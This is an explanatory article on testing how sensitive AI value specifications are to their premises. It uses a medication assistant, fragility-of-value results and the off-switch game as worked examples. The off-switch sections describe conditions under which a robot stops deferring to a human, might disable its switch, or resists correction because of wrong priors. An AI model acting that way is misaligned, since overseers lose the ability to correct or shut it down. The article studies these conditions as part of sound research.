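# Testing How Sensitive Formal Specifications of AI Values Are to Their Assumptions

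## What is being tested and what fragile means

A value specification is a precise statement of what an AI system should pursue or avoid. It can be a mathematical function, a set of ethical rules, a formula for adding up people's welfare or a document in ordinary language. No specification determines behaviour without further assumptions, or premises, about how likely an event is, how people will respond, which harms count and how much they count. A sensitivity test changes the premises and checks whether the recommended behaviour changes.

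Suppose a household assistant looks after an elderly woman's medication. At night it can wake her to ask whether she has taken her pill, or let her sleep. Its specification sets a penalty of 2 points for waking her and 20 for a missed dose. The choice also depends on the chance that she forgot, which the developer has to assume. If the chance is 15%, letting her sleep has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, more than the 2 for waking her, so the assistant wakes her. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so the same specification makes the assistant let her sleep.

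A flip is a change in the recommended action caused by changing a premise. The two actions tie at 10%, so a developer whose estimate is 15% is five percentage points from a flip. This distance, measured with every other premise held fixed, is the margin.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that ethical instructions almost always have the form "If the facts are such-and-such, then do A." These facts can seem unrelated to ethics. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade, where one room holds a large stock of insulin. If the borders were open, the next delivery would replace the insulin. Under the blockade, people outside the building could die if it burned, so a premise about shipping affects which room the robot should save.

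### Kinds of specification

A developer chose the points in the medication assistant's reward by hand. Developers can also have a system learn its reward from human choices. Many current AI systems learn partly from people's rankings of alternative answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The premises are then less visible, because they are in a theory of how people's choices relate to their values. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. One research team used the answers to estimate how much weight people put on saving, for example, a young person rather than an old one. The team assumed that respondents decided as utilitarians, by adding up benefits. The scenarios also left out race and ethnicity, and Kim and colleagues count that omission as an ethical choice too.

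Ethical rules such as "do not lie" need premises about what counts as a lie and what the listener already believes. A welfare formula, which adds up how well everyone's life goes, needs premises about who counts as "everyone" and whether one person's gain can be compared with another's. A written constitution is a list of prose principles that developers use to train or steer a model, and most of its premises are interpretations of those principles. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) reviews 172 papers and criticizes guidelines for too often describing values in non-specific language, so that developers must work out what the values mean in each setting and may do so inconsistently.

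### States, actions and rewards

Much of the mathematics in this area uses a model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step. The state at each step is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the hour, whether the woman is asleep, and whether the pill box is empty. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier history. A reward function gives a number to each step, and developers build the agent to maximise the total. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "wake her if the box is still full at eleven".

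Later rewards usually count for less, by a percentage per step called the discount rate. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and discount rate d, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + r₁/(1+d) + r₂/(1+d)² + …

Programmers often pick the discount rate d for convenience, because any positive rate keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite. But the choice is also a premise about values, because it sets how much future harms count. A harm fifty steps away keeps about 61% of its weight at a rate of 1% per step, but only about 9% at 5%.

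Regret is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one available in the same world. It is useful alongside the flip because flips differ greatly in how much value they lose, and choosing the wrong action loses little when the options are close to tied. An assistant that wakes the woman loses only 0.2 points a night if her true chance of forgetting is 9%, while one that lets her sleep loses 4 points if the true chance is 30%.

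### Three questions that people run together

A sensitivity test cannot show whether a specification is right, because that is an ethical question. For example, nobody should build a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, yet its behaviour would be very stable under changes to premises about what people want, because its goal does not depend on their wishes.

Machine learning research studies whether a trained system follows its specification. Training can give a system habits that its developers never wrote down, and finding them takes experiments on the system itself.

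Sensitivity tests address the separate question of whether the behaviour a specification implies depends on shaky premises. They often need no trained system, only a calculation of what an agent would do if it followed the specification perfectly.

Kim and colleagues discuss a robotic wheelchair that shows why the separation is worth the effort. The wheelchair learned to move through crowds by observing pedestrians, and since those pedestrians kept to the right, so did the wheelchair. They suggest that if it had been trained on a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people. The training would not have been at fault, because the wheelchair would have copied the pedestrians faithfully. Even if imitation was arguably the wrong goal from the start, a developer who had written down the premise "the pedestrians we observe are considerate" and then assumed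 the opposite would have found the problem before building anything.

### Sensitive, robust and fragile

Sensitivity is how much an outcome changes when a premise changes. Robustness is whether the outcome stays acceptable. Suppose reviewers will accept any policy that delivers at least 50 points of welfare. A policy that delivers 90 points under one premise and 60 under another is sensitive but robust. A policy that delivers 45 points under every premise is insensitive, but it never meets the reviewers' threshold.

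Usage in the literature is looser than this. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, defines robustness as the insensitivity of a decision's outcome to the assumptions behind it, but its list of robustness measures includes worst-case performance, which is closer to acceptability. The paper also describes the smallest combined change in a model's inputs that makes two options equally good, a distance related to the margin. It then calls the ranking with the smaller distance more robust. That must be a slip, since a more robust ranking takes a larger change to overturn.

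A specification is fragile when its recommended behaviour flips, or loses much value, under changes to its premises that are small compared with what is unknown about them. The medication assistant has a margin of five points. If pill-box records put the woman's forgetfulness between 13% and 17%, the recommendation holds across the whole range. If nobody has measured her forgetfulness and informed guesses run from 5% to 30%, the same margin is too thin. A specification can also become more fragile after deployment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded, externally monitored tool, but that highly capable autonomous systems change the world in which their developers defined the specification. For such systems, a range that covered the uncertainty at launch may soon be too narrow.

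All this assumes a premise that can be varied by degrees. Such premises are parametric, like the chance of forgetting, the discount rate, or the 20 points for a missed dose. A structural premise is a choice between different models or principles, such as whether the woman's stated wish not to be woken overrides the points altogether. It has no intermediate values, so it has no margin in the ordinary sense, and the tester can only swap one option for another and see what changes.

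Structural swaps can do a lot of damage even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, imagines Alice, who wants to be the only person eating cake, and Bob, who wants to be the only person eating pie. An AI that serves their preferences gives Alice cake and Bob pie. An AI that takes the Golden Rule as a moral fact may deny Alice cake because she would deny it to others, and deny Bob pie for the same reason. A forum post titled *On the fragility of values* suggests that most of the danger lies in defining values, and that they are reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full. In its example, a machine that maximises the sum of the right values and some stray goal can still produce a good result, provided that pursuing the stray goal takes little away from the right values. That seems plausible for stray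 goals that need few resources, but much less so for goals that compete with the right values for resources.

A specification should still be sensitive to some premises. If a doctor reports that a double dose is dangerous, an assistant that might prompt one should change what it does, and a specification that lets it carry on is defective. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which premises should change the assistant's behaviour. Real evidence of harm should change it, but varying the discount rate a programmer picked for convenience should not, at least within the range that reasonable people would accept.

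### The thesis that value is fragile

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the word "fragile" to this field. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future not shaped by goals inherited in reliable detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish not to repeat itself might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. The LessWrong forum's entry on *complexity of value* compares this to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

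The thesis that value is fragile concerns errors in the values themselves, whereas a premise test also covers errors about facts and in models of people. The two overlap, since a specification that leaves out boredom in effect has a structural premise that novelty has no value of its own. But the thesis is incomplete until someone specifies which errors are involved and how hard the system optimises.

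In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that the world has a finite number of possible states and that humans score each one between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the agent's scores differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of states. They call the agent's scores catastrophic if, as optimising power grows without limit, the expected human score always falls to that of the worst state. They prove that, if humans do not score all states alike and score none a perfect 1, catastrophic scores can satisfy the training guarantee exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states. One wrongly scored state is enough, because the agent can score the worst state above all the others.

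Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. Humans score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that makes two trains crash, 0. The agent agrees on the first three and scores the crash 1. Cross and colleagues also give a formula for an optimiser of adjustable strength k, under which the probability of a state is proportional to its starting probability times e raised to the power k × score. Applied to the junction with equal starting probabilities, the formula gives these averages:

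| Optimising power k | Expected human value, correct scores | Expected human value, one wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The error is the same in every row, but it causes a modest loss at low power and a train crash at high power. Adding switches makes the guarantee harder to meet, because ten switches have 1,024 settings and a single wrong score among them breaks it.

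The theorem shows that catastrophic scores are possible, but not how likely training is to produce them. The result is also weaker if humans regard some states as perfect, because the agent's scores must then be wrong about all of those states and one more to be catastrophic. With at least three distinct scores and 100 states, ten of them perfect, the threshold rises from 1% to 11%. Hanson (2025) took up the wider argument again in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

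### Where the methods come from

Many of the specifications came from machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical reasoning into machines. Allen, Wallach and Smit published *Why Machine Ethics?* in 2006, and planning research such as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) still cites it. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on value alignment began to appear in earnest around 2015.

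The testing methods came from engineering. Sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistical design of experiments in the early twentieth century and, as Razavi and colleagues recount, took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computer models became common. The online textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* gives the most widely used definition, by the statistician Andrea Saltelli: the study of how uncertainty in a model's output can be divided among the sources of uncertainty in its input. Those inputs may include the model's structure as well as its numbers, so the method covered structural assumptions long before anyone applied it to AI values.

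Policy analysts faced a harder version of the problem, in which people cannot agree even on the ranges. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed looking for strategies that hold up across a vast range of plausible futures, an approach that grew into Robust Decision Making. Disagreement about how to value outcomes is normal for AI values, so this tradition fits them more closely than most of engineering does.

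Testing the sensitivity of value specifications adapts existing methods and is not yet an established discipline. Engineers routinely vary a model's inputs and attribute changes in its output to them, and some results about reward functions have been proved. But treating an ethical principle as another input to vary is still a proposal, with no standard procedure or agreed pass mark. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) notes that decision-theoretic work on alignment has concentrated on how systems might learn aligned behaviour and has given limited attention to how outcomes are distributed when the value specification itself varies.

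## Listing the premises and choosing the outcome to watch

A test starts with a list of premises, because a tester can vary only those that someone has written down. Two methods from RAND, an American policy research institute, help testers write this list. Planners have used both for decades, but applying them to value specifications is an adaptation.

### The XLRM table

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND researchers organised a study of economic growth and the environment with a four-part table called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside decision-makers' control that may determine whether their plan succeeds, such as how fast economies grow. L stands for policy levers, the actions decision-makers could take, mainly a pollution tax in this study. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, here the equations of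 a computer model. M stands for the measures people use to rank the results, such as income and life expectancy.

For a value specification, the levers are the actions or policies the agent can choose. The uncertainties are facts about people and the world, such as the chance that the woman forgot her pill. The relationships include the rule that turns values into a choice, normally maximising expected reward, and how people respond to the agent.

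RAND included its value judgements among the measures, including the weight of rich countries against poor ones and the discount rate, because it was using them to judge a plan. In a value specification, the weights are part of what is being tested, so the tester should list them as premises and choose a separate outcome to watch. The specification's own score is unsuitable because doubling every penalty in the medication example doubles the expected penalty without changing the assistant's behaviour.

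The table should also include the premises that the tester holds fixed. RAND listed the discount rate and said that it was kept constant, so readers can see what the study left out. The researchers also decided against more detailed models because none could produce a wide enough range of futures. A simulated household can be too narrow in the same way. If the woman in it always answers correctly, the simulation cannot show what the assistant does when she is confused.

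### Load-bearing and vulnerable premises

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if its negation would change the plans significantly, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. In a 2002 book of the same title, Dewar renamed important assumptions "load-bearing".

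Dewar gives the example of planning dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest will be available is load-bearing whatever the occasion, but much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. Once planners find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, they choose warning signs to monitor, act to keep the assumptions true and prepare for their failure.

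A premise of a value specification is load-bearing if changing it flips the recommended action or causes a large loss of value. "Vulnerable" should have a wider meaning than Dewar gives it, covering premises that informed people could reasonably dispute as well as those that evidence or events could prove wrong. For example, the woman or her doctor might well reject the premise that a missed dose is ten times as bad as a broken night's sleep, even though no future event will overturn it.

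Trying to negate each premise is also a good way to find hidden ones. The medication example assumed that waking the woman always prevents a missed dose, but she might mistakenly say she has taken the pill. If waking her works only a fraction q of the time, then at a 15% chance of forgetting, the expected penalty for waking her is 2 + 3(1 − q) points. The penalty for letting her sleep is 3 points, so waking her is better only if q is above two-thirds. Nobody had listed q as a premise, and it could easily be lower than two-thirds if the patient is half asleep.

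Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A fresh reader may add something obvious that the planners missed. Dewar also warns that plans introduce assumptions of their own. For example, a company that rebuilds its factories to match a cheaper competitor may be relying on stable interest rates without noticing. Similarly, a developer who has the assistant call the woman's daughter before waking anyone has added the premise that the daughter will answer.

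The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter, but concedes that it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented. Dewar and colleagues found it more useful on mature plans than on tentative ones, because people drafting a tentative plan have not yet had to make the difficult trade-offs. That is a reason to wait to apply the method to a value specification until the draft has weights or rules in it.

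### An inventory of premises

The following inventory is a proposed starting point for any value specification, with the medication assistant as the example.

| Premise | What to write down | Medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Form and weights of the objective | What counts, how much, and whether the parts simply add up | 2 points for waking her, 20 for a missed dose |
| Aggregation rule | Whose interests count and how to combine them | Whether her daughter's worry counts |
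| Discount rate and horizon | How much later effects count, and when counting stops | One night, or the whole course of treatment |
| Model of human choice | How what people say and do relates to what they value | Whether "don't wake me" is a settled wish |
| Model of the world | Probabilities, and what each action causes | 15% chance that she forgot; waking her prevents a missed dose |
| Strength of optimisation | How hard the agent pushes towards the highest score | Whether it wakes her for any expected gain, however small |
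| Situations tested | Which cases the test includes | Ordinary nights only, or also her first night home from hospital |

Developers can easily overlook the horizon, which is the length of time over which the assistant counts penalties. If it counts only tonight's, it ignores the possibility that a woman it wakes every night will unplug it. The choice of test situations deserves the same attention, because a specification can pass every test on ordinary nights and still reverse the assistant's behavior on the first unusual one.

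It also helps to note how someone could settle each premise. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a proposal for joint decisions by people and AI systems, sorts disputed premises into goals to reframe, beliefs about causes to investigate, and standards of evidence to negotiate. Pill-box records could show how often the woman forgets, but not whether her daughter's worry should count.

### Flips, regret, rankings and hard limits

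The tester then has to decide what to record when a premise changes. Suppose that three estimates of the chance that the woman forgot are all plausible and that waking her always works.

| Chance that she forgot | Expected penalty if she sleeps | Penalty if the assistant wakes her | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 2 | Let her sleep |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2 | Let her sleep |
| 15% | 3.0 | 2 | Wake her |

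The recommendation changes between 6% and 15%. If the assistant must follow one policy in all three cases, the better policy depends on the measure. Letting her sleep has the lower average penalty, at about 1.5 points against 2. It also has the lower maximum regret, because it is at most 1 point worse than the better action, while waking her can be 1.6 points worse. But waking her has the lower maximum penalty, at 2 points against 3, and is the only policy that satisfies a hard limit of, say, a 10% chance of a missed dose.

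McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why such disagreements arise. If one option beats another in every scenario, every measure they study ranks the two in the same order. If the better option varies between scenarios, two measures can rank the options in opposite orders when they focus on different scenarios, or when one uses absolute scores and the other uses regret. They advise matching the measure to the decision. Hard limits suit requirements such as a city never running out of water. Regret suits a planner who also worries about spending too much on unneeded reservoirs. McPhail and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to extreme scenarios when failure would be severe.

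For most value specifications, the tester should record flips first because, unlike regret, they do not depend on the scale of the points. If the tester is varying the weights, a regret figure means little until the tester says whose weights it uses. A regret figure also needs a familiar comparison, which RAND supplied by scoring past periods on the same scale as its scenarios. A regret of one percentage point was roughly the difference between the twentieth century as it happened and a century entirely like the 1930s and 1940s.

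The full ranking of policies is worth recording when the best policy might be unavailable, for instance because a regulator forbids it. Hard limits need to be recorded separately, because a policy can have low average regret and still do something nobody would accept.

### Setting the ranges before seeing the results

Each premise that the tester varies needs a range or a set of alternatives, and a stated reason for choosing them. Measurements are the best basis, but if there are none, the tester can use the spread of published estimates. For disputed values, RAND's practice of drawing ranges from the opposite ends of a debate works well because it keeps the tester from quietly excluding a position that people hold.

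*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) analysed water shortages in the Colorado River Basin under four sets of conditions. One set stayed close to recent history, a second followed climate projections, a third used reconstructions of the distant past, and a fourth spanned all the others. Changing the ranges in this way changed both the influence of each uncertain factor and the ranking of water users by robustness. The study also criticises the habit of treating uncertain factors as independent. In the medication example, confusion could make the woman more likely both to forget her pill and to give the wrong answer when the assistant wakes her, so testing those two premises separately could miss the worst nights, when both happen.

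Fragility depends on how the margin compares with the range, so a tester who already knows where the flip is can get either verdict by choosing the range. The medication assistant flips at 10%, so a range of 11% to 20% makes it look safe and a range of 5% to 20% makes it look fragile. Either range might seem reasonable to someone who had not seen the calculation. The tester should therefore write down the ranges, the reasons for them and the outcome to watch before calculating anything. If new information later justifies a change, the tester should keep the original entry and report both results. RAND's table includes a simple version of this record, in which italics mark the factors that the researchers added after the study began.

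### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is small enough for a tester to write out every premise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U but the robot does not. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it can act at once, ask first or switch itself off. If it asks, the human either lets it continue or presses the off switch. These are the payoffs, which the robot and the human share:

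| Robot's choice | Human would press the switch | Human would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer is the expected value of asking minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value according to the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise.

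Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, so the robot never gains by bypassing her. Asking her avoids the loss from acting at once when U is negative, and secures the gain that switching off would forgo when U is positive. Δ is the smaller of these two expected benefits, neither of which can be negative. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

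Suppose the robot believes the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Asking a rational human has an expected value of 9, because she stops the action when it would be harmful, so even a fairly confident robot should ask. The robot has a reason to ask only because her choice carries information about U. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 2, and the robot should act at once.

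The robot's deference therefore depends on the human being rational, and that premise can fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They show that if the robot is certain of U, asking is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly states that deference weakens if the human is irrational or the robot is overconfident. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) identifies a more basic premise, that the robot is already trying to serve the human's interests, and calls building such a robot a difficult open problem.

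The theorem also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Researchers have since relaxed several of the game's assumptions, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a version in which the human and the robot observe different things.

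### A simplified version for worked numbers

The worked numbers here use a simplification that is not in the original paper. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The human makes the wrong choice with probability p, however much is at stake, and asking reduces utility by c.

The normal distribution comes from the original paper, but the constant error rate does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 0.5, she errs about 45% of the time when the action is worth 0.1 or −0.1, but only about 2% of the time when it is worth 2 or −2. A constant rate fits mistakes such as misreading the robot's message, and it implies more errors when the stakes are high. The choice between these two models of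 human error is a structural premise.

The constant rate is a special case of the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), except that p there is the probability that the human chooses correctly. The printed statement of the paper's main theorem has the wrong probability in one term, so it is safer to check the algebra against the proof.

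Let B be the expected loss that a perfect human would prevent by stopping harmful actions:

B = s·φ(m/s) − m·(1 − Φ(m/s))

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. An error costs the full size of U, whether the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one. The average size of U, ignoring its sign, is m + 2B, so errors cost p(m + 2B) on average. When m is positive, the alternative to asking is acting at once, and the robot should ask if

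B − p(m + 2B) − c > 0

The left-hand side is the surplus from asking. When m is negative, the alternative to asking is switching off, and the same formula applies with |m| in place of m. When p and c are both zero, the surplus is B, which is positive whenever the robot is uncertain, as the original theorem requires. When c is positive, a sufficiently confident robot does not ask even a perfect human, because B is less than c.

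The base case is m = 0.5, s = 1, p = 0.1 and c = 0.05. The action then has a 69% chance of being good, with an average value of about 1.01 when it is good and −0.64 when it is bad. This gives B = 0.198. Errors reduce the value of asking by 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 × 0.198) = 0.090, and the surplus is 0.198 − 0.090 − 0.05, or about 0.058. The robot therefore asks, because asking is worth about 0.558 in total, compared with 0.5 for acting at once and 0 for switching off.

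| Part of the XLRM table | Off-switch game, base case |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Mean value of the action m = 0.5; spread s = 1; human error rate p = 0.1; cost of asking c = 0.05 |
| L: levers | Ask first, act at once or switch off |
| R: relationships | Normal belief about U; errors equally likely at all stakes; the robot maximises expected value to the human; one decision |
| M: measures | Main outcome: a flip from asking to another action. Also regret, and the chance that a harmful action goes ahead |

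How much the choice appears to matter depends on the measure. Acting at once instead of asking has a regret of only 0.058, but it raises the chance that a harmful action goes ahead from about 3% to 31%. A reviewer with a hard limit of 5% on that chance would insist on asking, despite the small difference in expected value.

A designer can set the spread s, the robot's uncertainty, higher or lower than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. It was hard to correct when overconfident and less useful when underconfident. A tester who varies s should therefore say whether the evidence is changing or only the robot's confidence in it.

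## Changing one premise at a time

The simplest test, routine in engineering, varies one premise at a time. For each premise, it gives the margin and the derivative, or slope, which is the rate at which an outcome changes when the premise changes slightly. The tester has to take the slope of a quantity such as the surplus from asking, because the recommendation itself does not change until it flips.

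In the base case of the off-switch game, asking beats acting at once by 0.058.

| Premise | Base value | Slope of the surplus | The robot stops asking when | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking c | 0.05 | −1.00 | c rises above 0.108 | +116% |
| Human error rate p | 0.10 | −0.90 | p rises above 0.165 | +65% |
| Mean value of the action m | 0.5 | −0.35 | m rises above 0.68 | +36% |
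| Spread s | 1 | +0.28 | s falls below 0.79 | −21% |

The cost of asking has the steepest slope and the spread has the shallowest, but the percentages give the reverse order. Neither column ranks importance, because the slopes depend on the units and the percentages depend on the size of the base value.

Slopes are still useful when each run of a model takes a lot of computation, because dividing the surplus by the slope estimates the margin. The estimate is exact for c and p, since the surplus changes linearly with each. For m, it puts the flip at 0.67 when the actual value is 0.68, which is close enough for most purposes.

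The shortcut fails where the outcome's slope changes abruptly. The surplus peaks at 0.27 when m = 0 and initially falls at a rate of 0.5 as m moves away from zero in either direction. A program that estimates the slope by taking a small step each way would get zero, as if m did not matter. Yet the robot stops asking and acts at once when m rises above 0.68, and it stops asking and switches itself off when m falls below −0.68.

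### Comparing a margin with what is known

A developer can check whether the margin is wide enough by measuring the human's error rate. Suppose the human makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions of this kind. The usual 95% confidence interval for her error rate then runs from about 5% to 18%. That range includes 16.5%, where the recommendation flips, so the recommendation to ask is not yet secure. If she makes 40 mistakes in 400 decisions, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%, and the recommendation holds across the whole range.

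The mean and the spread describe the robot's beliefs, which are harder to observe, but the tester can use them to calculate what share of such actions should turn out to be harmful. That share is about 31% when m = 0.5 and s = 1, and 25% at the value of m where the conclusion flips. The tester could check records of past actions to see which figure is closer to the truth.

The error rate in the formula is the robot's estimate, which may differ from the human's true error rate. *The Veto Variable* cites Carey's objection that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent it. In the base case, a robot that estimated the human's error rate at 20% would bypass her even if she actually erred 5% of the time. The tester should therefore vary the robot's estimate and the true rate separately.

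Splitting a premise in two can also help. Wängberg and colleagues allow the human to err at one rate on good actions and at another on harmful ones. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when harmful, and the human's reliability in each case. Replacing the bell curve with any other belief that has the same first three numbers therefore leaves the robot's choice unchanged.

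In the base case, the robot stops asking if the human blocks more than about 18% of good actions, but it keeps asking if she lets through up to 39% of harmful ones. Blocking good actions matters more because they are more common and have larger effects on average. To meet the reviewer's hard limit of 5% on harmful actions, the human can miss no more than about 16% of them. If she misses between 16% and 39%, the robot still asks her, but the limit is broken.

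### How confidence uses up the margin

The margin for human error shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If asking costs nothing, the robot tolerates an error rate of up to B/(m + 2B), where B is the expected loss that a perfect human would prevent. With s = 1, this gives:

| Mean value m | Chance that the action is harmful | Highest error rate at which the robot asks |
|---|---|---|
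| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The tolerated rate of human error falls faster than the chance that an action is harmful. At m = 2, a human who is right 99% of the time is not reliable enough, even though about one action in 44 is harmful. Nearly all of her mistakes would block good actions, and the value lost this way would exceed the harm her correct interventions prevent.

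A small cost of asking makes this worse. At the base cost of 0.05, the robot does not ask even a perfect human once m exceeds about 1.26. A specification that passes the test when the robot is new may fail after the robot has learned more, even though neither the specification nor the human's reliability has changed. The test should cover the levels of confidence the robot is likely to reach in use.

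### The region of rewards that keeps a policy optimal

The same idea applies to reward functions in general. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with 10 deliveries and 3 near misses a day, or a slow route, with 6 deliveries and 1 near miss. Each delivery adds 1 point and each near miss subtracts w points. The fast route's score is 10 − 3w and the slow route's is 6 − w, so the fast route scores higher as long as w is below 2. A developer who sets w at 1.5 has a margin of 0.5 before the two routes tie.

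If the robot can also stay in the depot for 0 points, its choice flips a second time, at w = 6. It takes the fast route when w is below 2 and the slow route when w is between 2 and 6, and it stays in the depot when w is above 6. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a similar pattern holds in a much larger class of problems. As one linear parameter varies, the optimal policy changes only at critical points and stays the same between them. The tester can therefore look for the few critical points instead of sampling many values of w, which could miss a change.

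With more than one weight, the intervals become regions. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, weighted by how often the policy takes that step, with later steps discounted. Comparing two policies therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid comparing every pair of policies by using a condition from earlier work by Ng and Russell. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, following it is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to it. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies but only 20 such inequalities for each policy.

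The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides, and the margin is the distance from the chosen rewards to the nearest side. If the delivery robot earns b points per delivery and loses h per near miss, the fast route beats the slow one when h is less than 2b. From b = 1 and h = 1.5, the developer can raise h by 0.5 or lower b by 0.25 before the policy changes. The straight-line distance to that side is about 0.22, less than either single change, because the shortest path changes both b and h.

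These single margins can still provide a guarantee about joint changes. Because the region is convex (a straight line between any two points in it stays inside), a joint change cannot cause a flip if the sizes of its individual changes add up to less than the smallest single margin, here 0.25. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) measures change this way for a designer who sets rewards for another agent. If the reward function has a given margin, the designer's result stays the same as long as the agent's errors in perceiving the rewards total less than that margin.

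A tester should express the margin relative to the size of the rewards, since multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply the margin by ten. The sensitivity output of standard linear-programming solvers can also mislead. Oh and Kim point out that it analyses each reward separately, so its ranges do not describe the exact boundary. Their algorithm crosses each side of the region into the next one, so it finds which policy would become optimal as well as how far away the flip is. For a specification, the new policy can matter more than the distance, since a flip from the fast route to the slow one is harmless compared with a flip to driving on the pavement.

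*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses a region of this kind to test a finished robot. The tester reads the robot's reward weights and checks whether they satisfy the inequalities that the human's values imply, without working out the robot's whole policy. It is not enough for the human's preferred policy to be among the robot's optimal ones, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and would pass that check.

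All these theorems are about rewards and assume that the way the world works stays fixed. If the premise being changed is a fact about the world, such as the probability of moving from one state to another, the boundary may be curved. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) shows that typical questions of this kind, such as whether one medical treatment remains more cost-effective than another, become polynomial inequalities. A tester can still solve for the range in which the decision holds, but the guarantee from convexity no longer applies automatically.

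### Swapping the model of the human

Slopes cannot detect the effect of a structural premise, such as the base case's constant error rate. The alternative is the original paper's human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a normal belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formula that accepts any smooth curve π relating the value of an action to the chance that she allows it:

Δ = s² × (average slope of π) − |m| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

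The first term is larger when the human's choices track the value of the action more closely. The second is the loss the robot would expect if something unrelated to that value, such as lightning, overruled it just as often.

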